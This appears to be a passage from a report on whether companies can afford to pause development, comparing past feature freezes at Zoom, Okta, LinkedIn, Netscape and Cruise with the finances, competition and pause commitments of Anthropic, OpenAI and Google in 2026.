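At least three companies with strong rivals halted new features for two or three months, much as Microsoft did in 2002, and kept growing, which suggests that a company doesn't need a near-monopoly to get through such a stop. They were Zoom (video meetings), Okta (company logins) and LinkedIn (professional networking). Two others fared badly. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, went more than three years without a major new version. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), took its driverless cars out of service in 2023 and lost its funding a year later.

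| Firm | What stopped, and for how long | How easily customers could leave | Main rivals | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Most new features, 90 days from April 2020 | Easily, above all small customers who paid monthly | Microsoft, Google, Cisco | Revenue up 326% in the year to January 2021 |
| Okta | Most product launches, about 90 days from November 2023 | Slowly, because of long contracts and high switching costs for many | Microsoft | Revenue up 15% in the year to January 2025, shares down 13% in 2024 |
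| LinkedIn | New features, two months from November 2011 | Freely, but without their contacts | Other social networks and job sites | Record results in 2012 |
| Netscape | Major new versions, over three years from 1997 | Easily, since a rival browser came with Windows | Microsoft | Market share fell throughout |
| Cruise | Driverless rides, from October 2023 | They had to leave at once | Waymo | GM ended its funding in December 2024 |

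### Zoom

On 1 April 2020 Eric Yuan, Zoom's founder and chief executive, announced a feature freeze and moved all the company's engineers to trust, safety and privacy for 90 days. Zoom had built its product for large organisations with IT departments. When the pandemic lockdowns began, millions of people started using it without IT support, and outsiders broke into their meetings. Morris (2020) reported in *Zoom stock down after schools and businesses banned the meeting app* that New York City's schools had banned Zoom and that the company's shares fell by as much as 14.5% on the morning of 6 April. Companies including Daimler and Bank of America also banned or restricted it.

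Zoom's freeze came at what looked like a bad time, when millions of people were choosing a video service for the first time. Fortune reported in late April that Facebook had launched a similar product and Google had made its video meetings free. Customers could also leave easily. Those with ten or fewer employees brought in 30% of Zoom's revenue, up from 20% a quarter earlier, and Zoom told investors in June that they generally paid by the month.

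Yet sales rose much faster than Zoom expected. In early June, two-thirds of the way through the freeze, it forecast revenue of at most $500 million for May to July. It later reported $663.5 million in its quarterly filing, up 355% on a year earlier. Deepwater, an investment firm, estimated that Zoom's users had grown by about 350% in three months, compared with 200% for Cisco's Webex and 100% for Microsoft Teams. Deepwater's figure for Zoom is doubtful, because Zoom's count of people joining meetings rose thirtyfold between December and April, but on either measure Zoom was growing faster than its rivals.

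The pandemic caused most of this growth. Zoom's share price fell 19%, from $500 to $404, after good news about a vaccine in November 2020 (Vailshery), a bigger fall than the one after the school ban. Revenue growth had slowed to 21% by the quarter that ended in January 2022 (Zoom, 2022).

Growth that fast could have hidden a real loss of customers. If the freeze cost Zoom a tenth of its sales between May and July, revenue would have grown by about 405% without it instead of 355%, and nobody could have detected the loss from the accounts. The freeze may also have gained customers by stopping the bans from spreading. Zoom could easily pay for it. In the quarter to April, the company spent about $21 million on all its research and development, excluding stock-based pay, or 6% of revenue, and it held $1.1 billion in cash and securities.

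Zoom's feature freeze was also only partial. Computer Weekly reported that Zoom released more than 100 new features during the 90 days, including a new version with stronger encryption, so customers who wanted a safer Zoom saw it improve throughout.

### Okta

Okta is a better test because it had no boom in demand to hide its losses. A weak economy had already led its customers to buy less, and its largest rival, Microsoft, sold a login service alongside its other business software.

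In autumn 2023 attackers broke into Okta's customer support system. Okta first estimated that the attack had affected 1% of the customers who used the system, then found by the end of November that it had affected all of them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Todd McKinnon, the chief executive, told investors on 29 November that new products and features would come out about 90 days late. He made an exception for a product that controls access to a company's most sensitive systems, which went on sale that week.

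Cybersecurity Dive described Okta's hold as a 90-day pause in product development. It reported that more than 400 of Okta's 1,000 engineers were working full-time on security in February 2024, so the pause was probably less complete than Microsoft's in 2002.

The loss was clearest in new business. Okta gained a net 400 customers in the quarter before the hold and a net 150 in the quarter to January 2024, which contained most of the hold. If the breach and the hold caused the whole difference, Okta missed out on 250 customers, or 1.3% of the 18,800 it had. The hold alone must have accounted for fewer, since the breach would have put some buyers off anyway.

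Existing customers seem to have been fairly loyal. The value of subscriptions they had signed but not yet used grew by 13% in the quarter of the hold, up from 8% in the quarter before, though Okta attributed part of the improvement to longer contracts. McKinnon called the attack's financial effect minimal, but Brett Tighe, the finance chief, said it probably had some effect that Okta could not measure, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

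In November 2023, Okta forecast revenue growth of about 10% for the year to January 2025, partly to allow for the breach. Revenue instead grew by 15% to $2.61 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2025), about $140 million above the top of the forecast. Growth was still slower than the previous year's 22%. The weak economy, the breach and the delayed products could all have contributed, but the accounts don't show how much each did. Okta's shares fell by 13% in 2024 but had risen by about 35% by early March 2025, according to NBC Bay Area.

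Long contracts gave Okta time. The average contract lasted just over two and a half years, so if renewals were spread evenly, in any 90-day period only about a tenth of customers had to decide whether to stay. McKinnon also told investors that some customers used Okta lightly and could leave easily, while others had connected it to many of their own systems and would find leaving much harder.

Okta paid for the hold without monopoly profits, or any profits under standard accounting rules. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it had not reported a quarterly profit since listing its shares in 2017. But its operations were bringing in more cash than they used, and it held $2.1 billion in cash and short-term investments, or $820 million after subtracting its remaining convertible debt.

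Okta's case is therefore good evidence that a firm can stop work without a monopoly. It is weaker evidence that a firm can do so without any protection from competition, because contracts, switching costs and cash all protected Okta.

### LinkedIn

By November 2011, LinkedIn's engineers were exhausted from keeping an overloaded site running. Kevin Scott, the head of engineering, froze new features for two months so that they could rebuild the underlying systems, which were holding the company back. The project was called Operation InVersion. LinkedIn had gone public only that year, and Scott said it was "a scary thing" to tell managers that nothing new would appear for two months with "all the world looking at you", according to a Bloomberg Businessweek article that the blog news303 (2013) reposted.

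Before the halt, LinkedIn released changes to the whole site once every two weeks. Afterwards it could update each product separately, up to twice a day, according to Fortune's *Why your inbox is being flooded by LinkedIn* (2013). In its letter to shareholders, LinkedIn (2013) credited the rebuilt systems with faster product development in 2012. It credited the new products with record site use and financial results.

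LinkedIn's halt very probably caused the faster releases, since the engineers had rebuilt the systems for that purpose. Its effect on the financial results is less certain, because the company was already attracting more members before the halt. But a small gain in productivity can make up for the work lost in a halt of this kind. A team that stops for two months still completes a normal year's work if it works 20% faster for the other ten.

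LinkedIn is weaker evidence than Okta about firms in competitive markets because it was protected by the same kind of network effect as Windows. A member could join another site in minutes but would have to leave behind a network of colleagues and recruiters. LinkedIn also had a different motive from a company that stops mainly to protect others. It expected the halt to speed up its later work, so it had a commercial reason to stop even if no customer noticed the improvement.

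### Netscape

Netscape went years without a new browser while competing with a strong rival. After releasing version 4.0 in 1997, it decided to discard the code and write a new browser from scratch. It never released a version 5.0, and version 6.0 came out only in November 2000. In *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (Joel on Software, 2000), the programmer and blogger Joel Spolsky called the rewrite the "single worst strategic mistake" a software company can make. He argued that old code contains years of fixes recorded nowhere else, and that a company can't spare the time to redo them while competitors advance.

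Lou Montulli, one of the browser's original programmers, agreed and told Spolsky that the rewrite was a major reason he had resigned (Joel on Software, *Netscape Goes Bonkers*, 2000). The programmer Rob Landley also thought the warning was mostly good advice. He pointed out that Linux developers avoid the problem by turning old code into new code step by step (Landley, *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, 2007).

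Spolsky probably blames the rewrite too much. Microsoft included its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows, gave it away, and pressed PC makers and internet providers to favour it. These tactics were central to the antitrust case against Microsoft, and they began before Netscape released version 4.0. Netscape would probably have lost users even if it had improved its browser every year, but the rewrite left it without new features to win them back.

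Netscape also never chose to pause. Its engineers worked throughout on a product that took much longer than planned, as Microsoft's did on Longhorn a few years later. Both delays lasted years, but Microsoft kept its desktop customers while Netscape's share collapsed. The comparison is rough, because Netscape competed with a free product that came with every new PC and Microsoft did not. It still suggests that market power matters much more in a delay of several years than in one of two or three months.

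### Cruise

Cruise withdrew its service, so it immediately lost its passengers and fares. In October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise car then struck her and dragged her along the road. California suspended the company's permits, and Cruise then halted its driverless service across the country. It later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the crash, according to a headline in AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024).

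On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and combine Cruise's engineers with its own. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand the business and the growing competition. Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, was moving into more cities, and Tesla planned to start a service in 2026, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*.

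The suspension probably contributed to GM's decision to stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, because Cruise stood still for over a year while Waymo expanded. But Cruise had already been very expensive. It had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 and brought in less than $500 million in revenue, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*, so it depended on GM's continued funding whether or not its cars were running. The crash and the false account of it had also damaged trust in the company, which a voluntary safety pause would not have done.

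Financing therefore decided whether Cruise could afford to stop. Okta could pay for its hold from its own cash, but Cruise needed its owner to believe that the robotaxi business would eventually earn back several more years of losses. A company in that position can fail during a stop even if every customer would return.

### What the successful stops had in common

Zoom, Okta and LinkedIn paused other product work for no more than about 90 days and kept their existing products available. Customers who were happy with those products had little reason to look for another supplier, and those who did look would have found competing products with only two or three months of extra improvements. A pause of that length would be riskier in a market where products improve very quickly, because customers might notice within weeks that a product had fallen behind.

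Zoom and Okta also each stopped work after a public scandal had made security many customers' top priority. Even Daring Fireball's *Quick Turnaround From Zoom on Mac Issues, But Their Story Remains Bullshit* (2020) praised the freeze, although its headline dismissed Zoom's explanation of its flaws. McKinnon recalled that the security chief of a large manufacturer had told him Okta's plans would be "more than enough" if the company was serious about them. Such customers would have had more reason to leave if Okta had launched its new products on time without improving security.

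The scandals also changed what the companies were willing to do. According to Axios' *Okta introduces new security plan after October cyberattack* (2024), Okta used its 90 days partly to begin security upgrades it had put off. McKinnon said companies usually know what they need to do to become secure. Okta could probably have afforded the same work a year earlier, when it would have helped customers more, but it had less commercial reason to do it.

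### The stops that nobody hears about

These cases can't show how often a stop succeeds, because companies have good reason to publicise the successful ones. LinkedIn described its rebuilt systems to shareholders only after a record year. IT Revolution (2023), which publishes management advice for software teams, later presented Operation InVersion as a model of successful change and called it "astonishingly courageous". A small company that froze its product, lost its customers and closed is unlikely to become a case study.

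Less successful efforts can go almost unnoticed, even at large companies. Okta's 2023 plan was its second security drive in 18 months. While explaining why the second would be different, Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, admitted that the first had moved too slowly and had too low a priority.

The companies that stopped also did so by choice, though only partly in Cruise's case, and presumably expected to survive. Others may have decided that they couldn't afford to stop and carried on without telling anyone. If many did, the success of Zoom, Okta and LinkedIn makes stopping look safer than it would be for a typical firm with strong rivals.

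## How exposed frontier AI developers are to rivals, customers and investors

Long contracts and its own cash helped Okta get through its 90-day hold. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more cash than Okta did, but their rivals are only weeks or months behind, and many of their customers can leave at short notice.

### How close the rivals are

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark tests into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which is one measure of the gap between developers. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

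These points can be converted roughly into time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average gap of 8 points, or about four months, between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. At that rate, one point is worth about two weeks, so Google was about six weeks behind in October and, if Argon was still its best model, about four months behind in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the two highest-scoring models in November. That puts OpenAI at most about ten weeks behind Anthropic.

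The scores are less exact than they look. Lee earlier reported 166 points for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By late October, Epoch had raised Astra's score by three points and Fable 5.1's by two, changes about as large as the gaps between the companies. Lee also found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A business that uses AI mainly for programming might not care if its supplier fell behind in mathematics.

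A developer that paused for two months would lose about four points relative to rivals that kept going. In October, that loss would have put either leader just below Google. Microsoft, by contrast, was years ahead of its desktop rivals in 2002.

Open-weight models matter too, because they are a cheap alternative for customers of a developer that pauses. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured their lag using a different index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. He counted how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

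Kimi's lag was only 64 days when the model became available to download on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so its size depends partly on the date of measurement. Raschka also points out that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Kimi is three months behind the best closed models, but its makers could need longer than that to catch up. Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi. The best closed score rose by roughly 14 points in the 84 days before it reached Kimi's level and by 31 in the 93 days after that. If open-weight models improve at the earlier pace, reaching Fable 5.2's score will take about six months.

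The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed ones. A developer that paused because of hacking risks would therefore have more time before open-weight models caught up, though rivals with closed models would still be close.

### What keeps customers from leaving

In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

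In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, equal to 12 weeks of revenue at the second quarter's rate. Microsoft had $7.7 billion of unearned revenue in June 2002, equal to about 14 weeks of revenue. Microsoft had already collected its money, while Anthropic's total can include sales that customers have yet to pay for, but contracts covered a similar share of each company's business. The bigger difference is that Anthropic could more easily lose the sales not under contract, because most of its customers have a good alternative and most Windows users did not.

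Business-spending data from Ramp, a corporate card company, showed Anthropic passing OpenAI among business customers in April 2026. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue also overtook OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter. The revenue comparison is uncertain, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. Still, the lead among business customers changed hands within a few years of the market's beginning, whereas Windows had held more than 90% of the desktop market for a decade.

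Anthropic could have passed OpenAI without many customers switching, by winning businesses that had never paid for AI before or that kept OpenAI as a second supplier. OpenAI's response is better evidence that customers can move. Dina reports that "aggressive price cuts" helped OpenAI's revenue recover in the third quarter, along with new models and a bigger push into AI agents. Price cuts would have helped less if businesses could not easily leave OpenAI's rivals, though some of the extra revenue probably came from existing customers who used more.

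Customers can also easily use models from more than one developer. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models. A customer of Google's cloud can move work from Claude to Google's own Gemini without finding a new supplier.

It is less clear how many customers would accept an open-weight model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one, and that either kind could handle tasks of under eight hours.

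The results were less encouraging in Epoch's own trial, which gave six models 11 tasks from its researchers' work, such as designing graphics and writing short reports. Mantell and Stewart reported that Fable 5.1 and Astra roughly tied for first place, while the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. The trial was small, with one attempt at each task, but it suggests that a paused developer would lose demanding customers mainly to rivals with closed models.

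Some customers can't easily switch developers. A company that has built Claude into the way its programmers write, test and review code would have to rewrite its instructions for a new model, repeat its security checks and find out what the new model gets wrong. This is probably much less work than replacing Windows, because the company keeps its own code and a new model can read the same files.

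Anthropic's net revenue retention suggests that customers don't leave as soon as a rival pulls ahead. This measure compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, counting those who left as spending nothing. It was about 900% in September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That rules out a mass departure but could hide a sizeable one. If customers who accounted for a fifth of the earlier spending had left, the rest would have to be spending about eleven times as much as before to produce the same figure.

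The other is what happened when Anthropic's models disappointed people. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that users disliked three of the company's Opus models, while Astra impressed them. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, but its revenue still rose by almost half. Mowshowitz mentions other possible reasons for the slowdown, including the time of year. Evidently a developer with somewhat weaker models can keep growing for a quarter when the whole market is growing this fast. Nobody knows whether it could keep growing after announcing that no new model was coming.

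Anthropic is trying to lock in its customers. Kahn reports that it offers lower prices to businesses that sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend. Anthropic would have less reason to offer these discounts if customers already found it difficult to leave. The contracts could protect its revenue during a later pause, much as Licensing 6.0 protected Microsoft's revenue between releases.

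### What an idle training cluster costs

The $100 million Microsoft spent on its stand-down went mostly to salaries. AI developers spend far more on computers for research than on researchers' pay, and the computers' owners charge for them whether or not a model is training.

Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, or $373 million a week. According to 赵 in *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's audited accounts, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research and development in 2025, or $204 million a week, probably mostly for training models. SpaceX disclosed before its listing that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month, or $288 million a week, for computing power at a single large site in Memphis.

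| Direct cost | Per week | For two months | Share of two months' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's engineers, 2002 | $12 million | $100 million | 2% |
| OpenAI's research computing at Microsoft, 2025 | $204 million | $1.8 billion | 82% |
| Anthropic's research computing, first half of 2026 | $373 million | $3.2 billion | 60% |

Anthropic spends about 30 times as much on research computing each week as Microsoft's halt cost per week. Adjusting for inflation would less than double Microsoft's figure. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so its weekly spending on research computing is about $70,000 per employee, while Microsoft's whole two-month halt cost about $11,800 per engineer.

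These sums overstate what a pause would add to a developer's costs. Anthropic would spend the $3.2 billion in a normal two months anyway, so a pause would not make it run through its cash faster, but it would delay its next model by two months. Safety researchers could use the machines for experiments in the meantime.

A developer could also use the machines to serve customers. In the third quarter Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing power rented under short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices than it pays under long contracts. That is about $385 million a week, slightly more than its weekly research bill in the first half of the year. If Anthropic stopped training, it could move some research machines to customers' work and let expensive rentals end, which might save money for a while. The saving would depend on whether the machines suited the work and how soon the rentals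 could end. Either side can cancel the SpaceX deal, for instance, but only with 90 days' notice, so the payments would outlast a two-month pause.

The idle cluster is therefore a weaker reason not to pause than its price suggests, at least while customers want more computing power than a developer has. If demand fell, it would be a stronger reason, because the developer would have no customers to serve with the spare machines.

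### Cash, commitments and shareholders

Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). OpenAI's was $20.9 billion. The two companies' finances have since diverged.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Operating result, second quarter of 2026 | Profit of $1.0 billion | Loss of $10.1 billion (adjusted) |
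| Operating result, third quarter of 2026 | Loss of $0.6 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Cash and short-term investments | $131.7 billion in June 2026 | About $25 billion in cash at the end of 2025, then $122 billion raised |
| Share listing | Completed in November 2026 | Confidential filing in June 2026 |

Adjusted results leave out some expenses, so the two columns are not directly comparable. By its own adjusted measure, Anthropic made a profit of $2.5 billion in the third quarter, about 15% of revenue. Its unadjusted operating loss included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

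If Anthropic paused, lost a fifth of its revenue, as the exposed firm did in the invented example, and cut no costs, its operating loss would rise to about $4 billion a quarter. The cash it held in June would cover that loss for eight years, whereas the invented firm ran out of cash in less than two.

That estimate is too generous, because Anthropic's bills will rise. In October, Kahn put its commitments at as much as $750 billion, including leases on chips. Rijo's November article on an amendment to the prospectus gives $895.4 billion, including deals signed after September. Nearly all of that is for computing and infrastructure over the next two decades. Spread evenly, it would come to about $45 billion a year, almost twice Anthropic's annualized spending on computing in the first half of 2026.

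Anthropic owes much of this money even if its customers use less. It told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments. It can easily pay for a short pause, but a lasting slowdown in growth would be much more dangerous. Microsoft had no comparable obligations in 2002.

OpenAI depends more on its investors' patience, so its position is closer to Cruise's than to Okta's. Its cash at the end of 2025 and the money it raised afterwards would cover a little over three years of losses at the third quarter's rate, and it has already spent some of that money. Losing a fifth of its revenue would add about $2 billion to its quarterly loss, an increase of less than a fifth.

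OpenAI spent only $46 million on buildings and equipment in a quarter and had no debt, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). Lenders therefore can't punish a pause by raising OpenAI's interest rate. But the company rents most of the machines it uses, so it needs a steady supply of money. In 2025 it paid Microsoft a total of $17.2 billion.

Anthropic's initial public offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any to date, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic may not have received the whole sum, because existing shareholders also planned to sell shares in the offering. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, when US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). This success in a falling market suggests that Anthropic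 could raise money cheaply that month. But the investors were buying into a company that had grown very quickly, and they might have paid much less for one that had stopped training new models.

Anthropic's shareholders could not easily end a pause they disliked. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic chooses the majority of the board. The law also requires the directors to weigh profit against both the interests of people Anthropic affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI.

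Even when managers control the votes, shareholders can sell their shares. A lower share price would make raising money more expensive and reduce the value of employees' share-based pay, which at Anthropic came to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Managers might therefore hesitate to pause for fear of losing researchers.

OpenAI was worth $852 billion when it filed for a listing in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In November it was still giving its quarterly results to investors privately. A company that plans to sell shares soon has more to lose from a pause than one that has just sold them, because bad news would lower the price it gets for them.

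### Google's advertising business

Google is the closest present parallel to Microsoft in 2002. It runs one of the world's largest advertising businesses, which can support its AI work as Windows and Office supported Microsoft's server business, so it doesn't have to persuade outside investors to fund each new model. Its legal history is also similar, since a federal court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search.

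Google has also already fallen behind and recovered. Mantell and Stewart write that Argon brought it closer to the frontier in October than it had been since February. Argon scored nine points higher than Google's previous model in their comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had scored 157 six weeks earlier, in early September. That gap exaggerates Google's progress, because Flash is its smaller and cheaper line of models. But Google kept developing new models throughout the roughly eight months it was further from the lead. A company that relied on investors' money might have had trouble raising more after such a period.

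When a customer leaves Gemini for Claude, Google recovers part of the lost revenue. It owns a stake in Anthropic, resells Anthropic's models, and expects about $121.3 billion from Anthropic's commitments to Google's cloud. Microsoft had no such income from Apache or Linux in 2002. Google could also rent out some of the machines that a training pause left idle, perhaps to Anthropic, which has been paying high prices for computing power at short notice.

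The parallel with Microsoft's protected business is weaker, because a delay to Gemini could threaten Google's search business, whereas the delay to Windows .NET Server did not threaten desktop Windows. People can now take many of their questions to a rival's chatbot. Like the monopolist in Gilbert and Newbery's model, Google may therefore have a great deal to lose by coming second. It can pay for a pause more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic can, but it may be no more willing to pause.

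### Microsoft then and the three developers now

| | Microsoft, 2002 | Google, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position against rivals | Years ahead on the desktop, strong rivals in servers | Six weeks behind in October, about four months in November | Level with OpenAI in October, up to ten weeks ahead in November | Level with Anthropic in October, up to ten weeks behind in November |
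| Customers | Captive on the desktop, free to leave in servers | Free to leave, but Google profits from some who do | Many can leave at short notice | Anthropic passed it among businesses in April |
| Main direct cost of a stop | Engineers' pay | Computing, some of which it could rent out | Computing, about $373 million a week | Computing, about $204 million a week in 2025 |
| Source of money | Windows and Office profits | Advertising profits | Investors' cash, with operations near break-even | Investors' cash, with large losses |
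| Need for new capital | None | Little | Not soon, but large commitments ahead | Continuing |

Anthropic and OpenAI could both pay for a stop as long as Microsoft's, but neither could expect to keep its customers through one as long as the wait for Longhorn. If open-weight models are three to six months behind, within about half a year of a developer stopping, anyone might be able to download a model as good as its best. Closed rivals would have passed it sooner. Switching costs and prepaid contracts might hold some customers for longer, even though they could download a comparable model for free.

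## What developers have promised to do while rivals continue

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each pay for a two-month stop, but they have promised very little about stopping while their rivals continue. Their written promises are useful evidence of what they think they can afford, because a company is unlikely to publicly promise something it expects would ruin it. The lack of a promise is weaker evidence that a company can't afford to stop. It may refuse to commit to a stop it could easily pay for, perhaps because it thinks stopping alone would do no good.

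### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The company promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated this as a promise not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model until safeguards had made the risk acceptable.

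The promise always allowed exceptions. The 2023 policy made one for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, a footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

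On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and dropped the unilateral promise. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following those industry-wide recommendations alone. For AI that could automate AI research, for example, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong case that even state-backed attackers could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep full records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish reports on the results.

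Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeats the main reason for the change, which is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research.

In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Tests had often failed to establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A company acting alone might also be unable to build the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged its own highest security standard for AI models "currently not possible" and likely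 to need help from national security agencies.

A monopolist would face that last problem too. Under the old promise, a developer that could not build the required safeguards would have had to pause until someone could, perhaps for years. Anthropic's withdrawal of the promise showed that it was unwilling to risk an open-ended pause, which doesn't mean it couldn't afford a two-month one. It had already introduced one stricter set of safeguards in May 2025, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, and said it had done so alone at reasonable cost.

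Anthropic can be criticised for giving up its commitment to pause, even though it did so before the commitment became hard to keep. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals continued, had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The timing is not much of a defence, since a promise to pause matters most when pausing is hard. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, nevertheless concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints was better than retaining commitments that Anthropic would not follow in practice. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

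### What Appendix A requires

Anthropic replaced the old promise with several, listed in Appendix A of the policy, that depend on its competitors. The two that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

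| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it must delay |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has made the case or no longer believes its lead is significant |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong case for safety | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it does |
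| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Any other | To "strongly consider" pausing | No |

Anthropic's promise for when it has a clear lead resembles the result of the race models, in which a leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. Anthropic does not define a significant lead. Suppose it were six months ahead and regarded any lead under two months as insignificant. If its rivals kept up their pace, it would have to delay for at most four months, even if Anthropic still could not show that its model was safe. In November 2026 Anthropic was at most about ten weeks ahead of OpenAI, so it could reasonably have concluded that it did not have to delay.

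Under this promise, Anthropic can also continue if it can't tell how close its rivals are, because the promise applies only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. That evidence may be hard to get, since developers can keep their best models private for months.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if *all* of them are careful, so a single developer with a highly capable model and weak safeguards is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic described this same situation when it explained the rewrite, and Appendix A contains no promise to pause in that case.

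Anthropic may still choose to pause, as version 3.1 of its policy made explicit in April after readers asked for clearer wording (Anthropic, 2026). It did so in November, when it postponed training its next model. If it instead goes ahead with a dangerous model mainly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, both its board and the trust that chooses most of the board must approve. It must also report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use competition as an excuse, but they don't prevent it.

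The definition of a highly capable model matters as much as the promises. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the definition's speed test, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. Two months later, Amodei wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If he was right, Anthropic may soon have to decide for itself whether its promises bind it.

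Amodei has gone further in his own essays than Anthropic has in its policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believed AI could be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He attached no condition about rivals. But outsiders would find it hard to tell when Anthropic ought to change its mind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

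### OpenAI and Google

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

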